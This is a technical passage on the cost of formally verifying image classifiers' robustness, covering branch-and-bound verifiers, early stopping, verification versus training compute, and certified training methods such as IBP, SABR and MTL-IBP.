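A cutting plane is an extra inequality that excludes part of the relaxation without excluding any real output of the network. The joint inequality for the two ReLUs in the previous section is an example, and it lets the verifier prove the small problem without branching.

α,β-CROWN has two methods for using such inequalities. GCP-CROWN adds them to bound propagation, with a multiplier for each inequality, much as β-CROWN does for splits. BICCOS derives new inequalities from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has proved the case in which ReLUs 3 and 8 are both on. No counterexample can have both of them on, so every other subproblem can use the inequality

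a₃ + a₈ ≤ 1

where a is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off.

NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, stores this kind of information as a logical clause, such as "ReLU 3 is off or ReLU 8 is off." If the search later turns ReLU 3 on, it can turn ReLU 8 off without computing a bound. Planet learns rules from conflicts in the same way.

Both approaches work best when the inequality or clause involves few ReLUs, because a fact about two ReLUs is useful in many parts of the tree, while one about 20 will rarely apply outside the part where it was derived. It therefore helps to find out which splits were necessary for a proof.

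### Choosing which subproblem to explore first

The order in which a verifier explores subproblems matters mainly when the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search. If the property is true, the verifier has to prove every subproblem regardless of the order.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, tested Oliva, a tool that starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks a subproblem higher if its bound is very negative or if it has been split many times, because more splits make the relaxation tighter and a negative bound more likely to reflect a real counterexample. One version always follows this ranking. The other sometimes chooses a lower-ranked subproblem at random, particularly early in the search, in case the ranking is misleading.

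Oliva was compared with a baseline that explores the tree level by level, and with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The test included three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. The table shows how many instances each tool solved.

| ReLUs | Instances | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, ranked | Oliva, partly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,172 | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
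| 6,244 | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| 6,756 | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |

These results are weak evidence about the cost of a proof, because Oliva was much faster than the baseline on instances with a counterexample but only about as fast where the property was true. Its largest speedup was about 80 times, while the median across all five networks was 2.2. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is also somewhat unfair, because α,β-CROWN is designed to run large batches on a GPU, and Zhang and colleagues used an eight-core machine and list no GPU.

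Zhang and colleagues chose the perturbation radii so that each instance needed at least one split, but the trees in this experiment were still fairly small. More than half of the baseline's trees had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems.

### Bounding the minimum from both sides

A verifier's lower bound alone doesn't show how close it is to the true minimum margin. The margin on any image in the input set is an upper bound on that minimum, but the margin on the image an attack finds may be far above it.

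*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines β-CROWN with a stronger search for upper bounds. It describes each unstable ReLU exactly, using the product condition y × (y − z) = 0 from the previous section. A general-purpose nonlinear solver then looks for an input with a low margin under these constraints. The solver may stop at a local minimum, but its solution is a real input, so the margin there is still a valid upper bound on the lowest margin.

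E-Globe also uses the result to guide branching, by recording which ReLUs are on at the solution and favouring splits that agree with this pattern. After each split, the solver starts from the previous solution, which makes it two to five times as fast. The search stops when the gap between the two bounds is smaller than a chosen tolerance, even if zero still lies between them. Li and colleagues therefore class E-Globe as an incomplete verifier.

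On ten MNIST images with a perturbation radius of 0.1, the upper bound was on average 0.43 above the true minimum and took 1.4 seconds to compute. The lower bound from α-CROWN was about 36 below the true minimum. A MILP solver took an average of 161 seconds to find the exact minimum. On CIFAR-10, the solver's time grew almost exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. With more than about 120 unstable ReLUs, the upper-bound search was typically 100 times as fast as the MILP solver.

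However, the MILP solver proves that no lower margin exists, while the upper-bound search only finds a low one. A fair comparison has to include the branch and bound that raises the lower bound, and Li and colleagues make that comparison for only one difficult image. For that image, the speedup grew quickly as they allowed a larger gap between the bounds. They also tested only small, fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 256 neurons, although the method can in principle handle convolutions.

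### Changes to a few pixels

Some attacks change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. The verifier then has to consider every possible choice of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to these choices instead of to the ReLUs. Each subproblem specifies a group of pixels and the minimum number of them that must change. For example, one subproblem might cover every case in which at least two of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 change. If its bound is negative, FocusBranch can replace the group with three smaller ones: {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. Every pair from the original group is in at least one of these, so no case is lost. When the minimum equals the size of the group, every pixel in it must change, and FocusBranch adds one more pixel in every possible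 way.

The bound for each subproblem is easy to compute. Linear bound propagation bounds how much each pixel could lower the margin. FocusBranch takes the largest of these effects within the group until it reaches the required number, then the largest remaining ones from the whole image. If it has fixed all the changed pixels and still can't prove the property, it uses a MILP solver.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, using a server with four H100 GPUs and a 48-core processor. The time limit was 1,800 seconds per instance, or 3,600 for the largest network. FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 instances, or 88 per cent. The table shows its results for five convolutional networks with 3,604 or 4,504 neurons, alongside those of the best earlier tool.

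| Changed pixels | Instances | FocusBranch | Best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 395 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 358 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 319 | 86% | 61% |
| 6 | 286 | 58% | 21% |

Going from five to six changed pixels multiplies the number of ways to choose them by about 130. Good bounds avoid much, but not all, of the extra work. On a convolutional network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine images for three changed pixels, taking an average of 13 minutes each.

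These percentages are higher than the verified accuracy would be because Deng and colleagues excluded images that the network misclassified or that had a known counterexample. They attribute the gain on convolutional networks mainly to processing subproblems in batches. On fully connected networks, the new way of splitting contributed more.

### Solved in seconds or not at all

The number of subproblems can double with each further split, so five more splits per path can multiply the running time by about 30. As a result, most instances either finish well within the time limit or would run far past it.

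Kaulen, König and Hoos measured this with a limit of 600 seconds per instance and one H100 GPU per run. The table shows their results for α,β-CROWN on six networks with convolutional layers. The fifth column assumes every unsolved instance used the full 600 seconds. The last two columns show the effect of stopping hopeless runs early.

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved | GPU-hours | Time spent on unsolved instances | GPU-hours with early stopping | Solved with early stopping |
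|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 193 | 51.7 | 99% | 2.5 | 192 |
| SRI ResNet A (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 198 | 51.7 | 97% | 3.9 | 197 |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 210 | 50.5 | 96% | 7.6 | 207 |
| ResNet 2B (CIFAR-10) | 703 | 619 | 15.2 | 92% | 4.3 | 619 |
| ResNet-medium (CIFAR-100) | 500 | 361 | 24.7 | 94% | 4.9 | 360 |
| ResNet-medium (Tiny ImageNet) | 500 | 421 | 14.6 | 90% | 4.5 | 421 |

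On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 193 instances in an average of about ten seconds each. It solved at most 15 of them after the first ten seconds, although the limit was 600 seconds per instance. The share of instances solved across all the benchmarks depends partly on how the benchmarks were made, since several leave out images that an attack or a quick bound can settle.

To stop such runs early, Kaulen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, every ten seconds, whether the verifier would finish in time. They stopped a run only if the classifier predicted a timeout with at least 99 per cent confidence. Across all three verifiers and all benchmarks, this reduced running time by an average of 64 per cent and left very few solvable instances unsolved. The classifier correctly identified 84 per cent of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the solvable instances that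 had run for more than ten seconds.

The saving doesn't account for the time needed to collect training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs, using four fifths of the instances on each benchmark to train the classifier and the rest to test it. In practice, the training instances would have to run to the full limit first, so the method is worthwhile only for verifying many more images on the same network. Early stopping returns the answer "unknown" sooner but doesn't prove anything new.

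### Recognising a run that will not finish

The most useful signs that an α,β-CROWN run would time out were the number of subproblems created, the number already bounded and the current lower bound. The number of unstable ReLUs was much less informative, probably because no run came close to splitting all of them. In the first few seconds, the initial bounds and the result of the attack also helped.

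A rough calculation can show whether it is worth continuing. Suppose the first bound was −0.9, and after 12 splits on every path the lowest bound is −0.6. Each split has raised the bound by 0.025 on average, so reaching zero at this rate would take another 24 splits on each path. Each remaining subproblem could then turn into about 17 million. The gain per split varies in practice, and some branches finish early, but the estimate is so large that these differences are unlikely to change the decision.

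If the lowest margin found by the attack is far above zero, the property is probably true and the bounds are too loose, so tighter initial bounds, cutting planes or clipping may be enough to prove it. If the margin is only just above zero, even a good relaxation will need many splits, and a counterexample may still exist.

Changing the verifier sometimes works too. Across the 690 instances in the Oliva experiments, NeuralSAT solved 47 that α,β-CROWN didn't, and α,β-CROWN solved 11 that NeuralSAT didn't. For a small network, a MILP solver with good initial bounds may finish first. A smaller perturbation radius makes almost any instance easier, but the proof then covers fewer inputs. Raising the time limit is usually the least effective change, because ten times as much time allows only three or four more splits per path.

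## Adding up the cost of verification and setting it against training

The costs in the previous sections are enough for a rough estimate of the total. Suppose a developer trains a convolutional network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 160 epochs. At 3F per image in each epoch, training costs

3 × 50,000 × 160 = 24 million F

The estimate for verification depends on two assumptions, which are round numbers and not measurements from a particular network:

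- The verifier needs linear bounds for 10,000 unstable neurons. Each neuron takes two backward substitutions, and an average substitution passes through half the network, so the bounds cost about 10,000F per image.
- Branch and bound costs 60F per subproblem. This allows for 20 gradient steps at 3F each: 2F for the bound and its gradient, and 1F for choosing splits and other overhead.

| Calculation | One image | 10,000 test images | Test set, in training runs |
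|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2F | 20,000F | 0.0008 |
| Attack with 50 steps | 100F | 1 million F | 0.04 |
| Linear bounds | 10,000F | 100 million F | 4.2 |
| 40 subproblems per image | 2,400F | 24 million F | 1 |
| 400,000 subproblems per image | 24 million F | 240 billion F | 10,000 |

Verifying a single image takes as much computation as the whole training run if it needs 400,000 subproblems, which corresponds to between 17 and 18 splits on every path. Most images need far fewer. But a test set has 10,000 images, so the linear bounds alone take about as much computation as four training runs, and an average of 40 subproblems per image adds the equivalent of one more.

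That average could come from 10,000 images that need 40 subproblems each, or from 9,999 images that need no branching and one that needs 400,000 subproblems.

A time limit of 100 seconds per image caps the total verification time for the test set at a million seconds, or 11.6 days, on a machine that verifies one image at a time.

### Which assumptions change the result

Some of the assumptions make little difference. *Fast and Complete* (2020), which describes an early GPU verifier, uses 10 gradient steps instead of 20. This halves the compute per subproblem and doubles the break-even point to 800,000 subproblems, which adds only one more split per path. Given the range for the backward pass in the first section, the training run could take from 16 to 32 million F, but linear bounds on the test set would still take as much compute as several training runs.

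The compute needed for the linear bounds matters more. For the small MNIST network in the earlier sections, computing them takes about 415F per image, or about 4 million F for the whole test set, which is a sixth of the training run. If the verifier also tunes the bounds on the intermediate layers for 100 steps, the total rises to about 83,000F per image, and the test set takes as much compute as 35 training runs.

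The training method can also change whether training or verification takes more computation. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimate that an attack with M steps multiplies the computation needed for training by M + 1. Adversarial training with eight attack steps would therefore take 216 million F, and computing linear bounds on the test set would take about half as much computation as training instead of four times as much.

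The number of hard images has the largest effect on the total and is also the hardest number to predict. If 100 of 10,000 images need 400,000 subproblems each, verifying those 100 takes as much computation as 100 training runs, before counting the other 9,900.

### Published training and verification times

Few papers report both training and verification times for the same network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does so for a training method called AD-CERT, and Mao and colleagues do so for six methods, including MTL-IBP. AD-CERT and MTL-IBP both combine an attack with interval bounds during training. All the networks use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional design, and the verifiers had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column divides the verification time by the training time.

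| Data set and radius | Training method | Hardware | Training | Verification | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | Part of an A100 | 3.3 h | 0.2 h | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | Part of an A100 | 1.1 h | 14.8 h | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | Part of an A100 | 7.4 h | 72.5 h | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | Part of an A100 | 4.4 h | 9.9 h | 2.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | Part of an A100 | 24.9 h | 42.8 h | 1.7 |
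| MNIST, 0.1 | MTL-IBP | RTX 2080 Ti | 1.9 h | 1.9 h | 1.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | RTX 2080 Ti | 1.5 h | 12.2 h | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | L4 | 10.0 h | 75.0 h | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | RTX 2080 Ti | 6.1 h | 15.6 h | 2.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | L4 | 41.7 h | 1.4 h | 0.03 |

Mao and colleagues report training and verification times for six methods in five settings, which gives 30 pairs. Verification took longer than training in 16 pairs, less time in 12, and the same time in two. The times were within a factor of two of each other in only seven pairs, so training time is a poor estimate of verification time, even for networks of the same design.

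On TinyImageNet, verification took 30 times as long for AD-CERT as for MTL-IBP, although the radius and network design were the same. The hardware and verifiers were different. AD-CERT training also gave interval bounds a tenth of the weight they had in MTL-IBP training, so verifying its network probably required branch and bound on more images.

The AD-CERT training times are somewhat too low because they don't include training the teacher, a second network that the method partly learns from. Mao and colleagues needed 7.8 hours on an L4 to train a network of the teacher's type for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Adding this to the 7.4 hours in the table would cut the ratio from 9.8 to about 5, although the two times come from different hardware.

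*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) gives an example in which training took longer than verification. Its method, CITRUS, protects a network against a single change that fools it on many images. Training on CIFAR-10 took 16.7 hours at 2/255 and 19.8 hours at 8/255, while verifying the whole test set took about 11 hours for each network. Training took this long partly because the method processes only five images at a time and runs a 20-step attack.

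### Checking the estimate against the measured times

The simplest of the six methods trains only with interval bounds, and Mao and colleagues estimate that this takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. At that rate, 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 take 48 million F. Training took 12,000 seconds on an L4, so the GPU processed about 4,000 F per second.

At this speed, the estimate of 124 million F for linear bounds and 40 subproblems per image comes to about 31,000 seconds for the test set. The measured time was 130,000 seconds, about four times as long, which is reasonable agreement for such a rough calculation. The difference probably comes from hard images, because the verifier used branch and bound only on images that two faster methods had failed to verify.

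The verifier averaged 13 seconds per image, so if it handled one image at a time, at most 130 of the 10,000 images can have been hard enough to take the full 1,000 seconds.

The measured times also explain why no single image in these experiments took as much computation as training. Ordinary training would take about 6,000 seconds at 4,000F per second. If branch and bound uses the GPU equally well, a run that stops after 1,000 seconds uses about 4 million F, which is a sixth as much as training and enough for about 67,000 subproblems. One proof can in principle take more computation than training, but the time limit ends the attempt long before that.

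All of these networks were trained with certified training methods. With ordinary training, many more images could reach the time limit. If all 10,000 did, verification would take 116 days.

### Finding the largest safe radius

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues look for each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network is provably robust. Finding it takes several proof attempts per image, because a proof at one radius doesn't show how much larger the radius could be.

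The search can skip many radii. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one. Suppose the candidates are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.015, and the critical ε is 0.006. A binary search needs four queries:

1. At 0.008, the verifier finds a counterexample.
2. At 0.004, it proves robustness.
3. At 0.006, it proves robustness.
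4. At 0.007, it finds a counterexample.

Bosman and colleagues use k-binary search, a variant that runs k queries at the same time. With k = 3, the search would test 0.004, 0.008 and 0.012 in the first round and 0.005, 0.006 and 0.007 in the second. This takes two rounds instead of four but up to six queries instead of four, so it saves time but not computation. The search can cancel queries that have become unnecessary, such as the one at 0.012 once it has found a counterexample at 0.008.

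In the estimate above, computing linear bounds at four radii per image for the test set would take about as much compute as 17 training runs. The actual figure is likely to be higher because the search keeps moving towards the critical ε, where the true margin is close to zero and the queries are hardest.

If the query at 0.006 times out in the example, the search can establish only that the critical ε is at least 0.005 and less than 0.007. Bosman and colleagues had this problem with convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. Complete verification took too much computation to give reliable distributions of the critical ε for these networks. They also found that adversarial training generally increased the computation needed for verification.

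A developer could reduce the cost by computing the critical values for some images and extrapolating to the rest. For 11 of 12 fully connected MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a developer could fit that curve to the solved images and use it to estimate the others. The critical values for the convolutional networks generally didn't follow this distribution, so the method is less reliable for them.

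### More properties on the same network

The number of classes also affects how much computation verification takes. CIFAR-100 has 99 rival classes per image instead of nine, so computing the linear bounds for the margins takes about 99F instead of 9F, which is still small compared with 10,000F for the intermediate neurons. In branch and bound, the difference can be much larger, because every rival class that the first bounds don't rule out needs its own proof. The verifier can reuse the bounds on the intermediate neurons for all of these classes.

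Some tasks need a long series of related proofs. For example, an explanation of a network's decision can be a set of pixels that guarantees the answer however the other pixels change within the allowed radius. A simple search for such a set tests one pixel at a time, so an MNIST image can need up to 784 robustness queries. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* speeds up the search by saving the last subproblems in each search tree and starting the next query from them.

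*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead keeps the combinations of ReLU states that one query has ruled out, much as NeuralSAT does within a single proof, and reuses them in later queries. If no image within a radius of 0.008 is a counterexample with ReLUs 3 and 8 both on, then none within 0.004 is either, because the smaller set contains no new images. A later query at 0.004 can therefore skip that combination. The reverse doesn't hold, so a search for the critical ε benefits most when it moves from a larger radius to a smaller one.

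### Verifying again after the weights change

A proof applies to only one set of weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply if a developer trains the network for one more epoch. The extra epoch takes 150,000F, while computing new linear bounds for the test set takes 100 million F, more than 600 times as much.

Incremental verification tries to reuse work from verifying an earlier network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that works when the old and new networks have the same architecture. It keeps the search tree from the old proof, removes splits that did little to improve the bounds, and starts verifying the new network from the final subproblems in the remaining tree. If it has to split further, it prioritises the kinds of splits that worked well before.

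Starting from the final subproblems saves only some of the bounds on its own. In a tree with 32 final subproblems, it skips the 31 others above them, which is just under half of the total. A larger saving requires a smaller tree, so IVAN also removes poor splits and chooses better ones. Its reported geometric mean speed-up on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks is 2.4 times.

That 2.4-fold reduction in computation is useful to a developer who updates a network once a month, but it is too small to make verification practical after every training step. A training step on a batch of 128 images takes 384F. Computing linear bounds for one image takes as much computation as 26 such steps, and would still take as much as 11 after the reduction.

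*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that can avoid the second proof by replacing each weight with a range and verifying the network for all the weights in those ranges. The proof stays valid as long as training keeps every weight inside its range. Computing the bounds takes no longer than for an ordinary network, but wider ranges make the bounds looser, so the method suits only small updates. If only the last layer changes, the verifier can instead keep its results for the earlier layers and recompute the rest.

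### What reduces the cost

The easiest improvement is to try fast methods first. The verifier for the AD-CERT networks skips misclassified images and runs an attack on the others, then tries interval bounds, linear bounds, tuned linear bounds and finally branch and bound, stopping as soon as one method settles the image. An attack that takes 100F uses a hundredth as much computation as the linear bounds, so it saves as much as it uses if it settles one image in a hundred. Interval bounds take 2F and need to settle only one image in 5,000.

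Attacks are especially useful on networks that aren't robust. König tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks on 100 images each at a radius of 0.012, using three GPU verifiers. At least one verifier solved 2,364 of the 2,500 instances. Of those, 2,262 had a counterexample and only 102 were proved robust.

Some networks are also much easier to verify than others. In tests by Kaulen and colleagues on one H100 GPU, α,β-CROWN solved 979 of 980 instances on a small convolutional MNIST network in 1.3 hours, or about five seconds per instance. The ResNet 2B network for CIFAR-10, listed in the previous section, averaged about 78 seconds per instance. Both sets of instances were the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images. At the same rates, the full test sets would take about half a day for MNIST and just over six days for CIFAR-10.

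Tighter bounds can save time even if each one takes longer to compute. Chiu and colleagues added branch and bound to their affine-image method and tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a timeout of 150 seconds per image. The method verified 49 per cent of the images and took an average of 49 seconds. β-CROWN, whose bounds are faster to compute but looser, verified only 12.5 per cent and took an average of 122 seconds, because it timed out much more often. As before, this result may not carry over to per-pixel limits.

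A developer can also verify fewer images. If the true verified accuracy is 60 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 images will usually give a result within three percentage points of it, with a tenth of the computation needed for the full test set. *Veriphi* (2026) uses 512 random images at each of five radii, with a limit of 60 seconds per run, so its 2,560 runs take at most 43 hours one after another. A sample is enough to compare two networks, but the images outside it remain unverified.

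Running proofs in parallel saves time without reducing the amount of computation. The proofs for different images are independent, so 100 GPUs could in principle verify the AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in about 45 minutes instead of three days. Training is harder to divide because each step needs the weights from the previous step. A developer with many machines may therefore wait longer for training than for verification, even when verification uses ten times as much computation.

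König notes that a CPU verifier can run one query on each core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole GPU for a single query. König's comparison of eight verifiers on 79 networks, with 100 images per network and several radii, took about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years, an average of roughly one GPU-hour and 18 CPU-hours for each combination of network and image.

### When verification costs more than training

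Verifying a few images takes much less computation than training the network. For the AD-CERT network at 2/255, verification took an average of 26 seconds per image, about a thousandth of the training time, and the 1,000-second limit was a twenty-seventh of the training time. Interval bounds and short attacks also take little enough computation to run on the whole test set.

The number of images at which verification takes about as much computation as training varies widely between networks. For complete verification of the AD-CERT networks, it is about 800 images on MNIST at 0.3, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4,400 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.1, it would be more than 150,000 images, far more than the test set contains.

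Verification usually takes more computation than training if the developer wants complete results for a full test set at a difficult radius, the critical ε of every image, or new proofs after each epoch. Verifying even a single image can take more computation than training if there is no time limit.

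## Lowering the cost: training for verifiability and certifying by sampling

A developer who lacks the compute to verify a network can train it differently to make it easier to verify, or accept a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. The statistical guarantee takes a fixed number of forward passes, but it applies to a modified version of the classifier.

### Training on the worst case

Certified training runs a fast verifier inside the training loop. For each training image, the program computes lower bounds on the margins over the whole input set and uses them in place of the margins to calculate the loss. This verified loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss.

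In the small problem from the first section, the margin is 2.5 on the original image, its true minimum is 0.5 and the interval bound is −1.5. A common two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.08 for the original image, 0.47 for the true worst case and 1.70 for the interval bound. Adversarial training uses the loss at the point an attack finds, which may be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.47, so it can underestimate the worst case. Certified training uses the loss from the interval bound, which is an overestimate.

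Suppose training halves the weight on each ReLU's output, so that the margin becomes

2.5 − 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The interval bound rises to 0.5, so a calculation requiring 2F of computation now proves the property. The network is now easier to verify because its output changes less when its input changes. A real classifier needs to respond to some small differences between images, so the same change can make it less accurate.

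The method that Gowal and colleagues introduced, called IBP after interval bound propagation, mixes the two kinds of loss:

loss = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (verified loss)

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos compare it with three later methods. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and one backward substitution per rival class for the margins. CIFAR-10 needs nine substitutions, but TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, needs 199. Researchers therefore developed a shortcut that bounds the loss directly. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the verified loss and the loss from an attack. SABR runs an attack first, then computes interval bounds for a small box around the image the attack finds.

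A step that uses only the verified loss takes about 6F per image, twice as much as an ordinary training step. Adding the ordinary loss brings this to about 9F. MTL-IBP needs more because of the attack. Adversarial training with eight attack steps takes 27F per image by the rule from the previous section, so MTL-IBP takes about 33F, 11 times as much as ordinary training. Over 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, this comes to 264 million F instead of 24 million.

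### Raising the radius gradually

Certified training usually fails if it starts at the full perturbation radius. In the earlier example of two convolutional layers, interval arithmetic turned a pixel radius of 2/255 into a radius of about 0.3 at the second layer's ReLUs. Two more layers of the same kind would raise the radius to about 60. The verified loss would then depend almost entirely on the width of the intervals, and shrinking the weights until the output hardly depended on the image would be the quickest way to reduce the loss.

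Training programs therefore start with a few warm-up epochs on the ordinary loss and then raise ε slowly from zero. Kaulen and colleagues increase ε exponentially for the first quarter of this ramp-up and linearly after that. Many programs also start from unusually small random weights and penalize wide intervals, reducing the penalty as ε approaches its final value.

The ramp-up takes much of the training run. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lasted 74 to 83 of the 160 epochs for the best MTL-IBP networks and 104 to 108 for the best SABR networks. Some networks also did better when trained at a larger radius than the one used for verification, sometimes 1.5 times as large.

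Gowal and colleagues also lowered κ from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so that training began with the ordinary loss and ended with the verified loss. Later researchers dropped this step, but Kaulen and colleagues found that it mattered, and that keeping κ well above zero until the end often helped.

### Why looser bounds can train better

The best current methods of certified training rely on interval bounds, even though these are much looser than linear bounds. One likely reason is that interval bounds vary smoothly with the weights, while some tighter bounds can change abruptly.

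CROWN's bound can jump because the slope of its lower line for a ReLU usually switches from 0 to 1 when the input's upper bound u exceeds the absolute value of its lower bound l. Suppose the margin is a single ReLU with l = −1. If u is 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the margin is 0. If a tiny weight change moves u to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to −1. Gradient descent can't account for such a jump in advance. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

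Training can also tighten loose bounds. Interval arithmetic ignores cancellation, so its error is smaller for networks that rely less on cancellation. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues penalise negative weights, because interval errors grow less when most weights in a layer have the same sign. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a weak penalty made networks much easier to verify and only slightly reduced accuracy and robustness. Beyond a certain strength, the penalty reduced them too much to be practical.

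However, looser bounds are not always better. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reaches a higher verified accuracy than IBP. At 8/255, training for the best CROWN-IBP networks switches almost completely to interval bounds by the end of the ramp-up.

The training loss doesn't have to be a valid bound, because a verifier checks the finished network. SABR's small box leaves out most of the input set, so its loss guarantees nothing about the rest. The loss is still useful if training with it produces a network that the verifier can certify.

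### Accuracy and verification time

Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method with 300 training trials per data set and radius, then verified some of the best networks with α,β-CROWN. The table shows one network per method, chosen for high verified accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the network classifies correctly. The last column gives the average verification time per image on one H100 GPU, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, across all the networks verified for that method.

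| Data set and radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 27 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 52 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 47 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% | 14 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 52.5% | 34.4% | 9 s |
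| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 54.9% | 35.0% | 16 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.2% | 35.3% | 12 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 32.1% | 21.6% | 16 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 30.8% | 22.2% | 15 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% | 46 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% | 37 s |

The newer methods are clearly better at the smaller radii. At 8/255, all four have verified accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, so there has been little progress since IBP appeared in 2018.

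Each method can also trade one kind of accuracy for the other. At 8/255, another IBP network has a standard accuracy of 62.2 per cent, 11 points higher than the IBP network in the table, but a verified accuracy of 28.3 per cent, 7 points lower. This trade-off remains the main objection to certified training, since even the network with the higher standard accuracy misclassifies more than a third of unaltered images.

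At a radius of 2/255, the methods with the highest verified accuracy also take the longest to verify. The best MTL-IBP networks give the verified loss a weight of only 0.001 or 0.002 at this radius, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. The best SABR networks use a box 1 to 3 per cent as wide as the full input set, compared with 30 to 50 per cent at 8/255. Training therefore does little to tighten the bounds at 2/255, and verification relies more on branch and bound. For the MTL-IBP network in the original publication, linear bounds alone gave a verified accuracy of 51.4 per cent, and complete verification raised this to 63.2 per cent.

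At 47 seconds per image, this extra verification takes 131 hours for a single MTL-IBP network on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Kaulen and colleagues report 237 hours for the tuning. If that covers all 300 trials, training a network and checking it with fast bounds took about 47 minutes on average, so complete verification takes more than 160 times as long. This ratio is much higher than the 7.5 in the previous section for the same method, data set and radius, but the hardware, verifier and training settings were different.

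Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total verification time for the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours, with little effect on which networks performed best. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set, which they followed to allow comparison with earlier work. When they chose the settings on a separate set of images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Part of this drop may be due to setting aside a fifth of the training images. Still, the accuracies in the table are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images.

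### Stable ReLUs

An earlier approach made networks easier for exact solvers to verify. A MILP needs a 0-or-1 variable only for each unstable ReLU, meaning one that can switch on or off under the allowed small changes to an image. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that encourages ReLUs to be stable. A stable ReLU can still switch between different images, so the network can remain useful.

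*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports results for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, for perturbations of up to 2/255. The smaller network had a standard accuracy of 61.1 per cent and a verified accuracy of 45.9 per cent. The solver took an average of 13.5 seconds per image, after almost 53 seconds to compute bounds and build the MILP. For the larger network, the building time rose to 336 seconds, and nearly 10 per cent of the images reached the solver's 120-second limit.

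The SABR network in the table above is about 20 percentage points better on both measures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the network design is different and the verifier is several years newer, but training for stable ReLUs alone is no longer competitive.

### Binarised networks

Jia and Rinard changed the network itself by binarising it, so that every weight is −1 or 1 and every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. Each neuron then only counts how many of its inputs have the right value and compares the count with a threshold.

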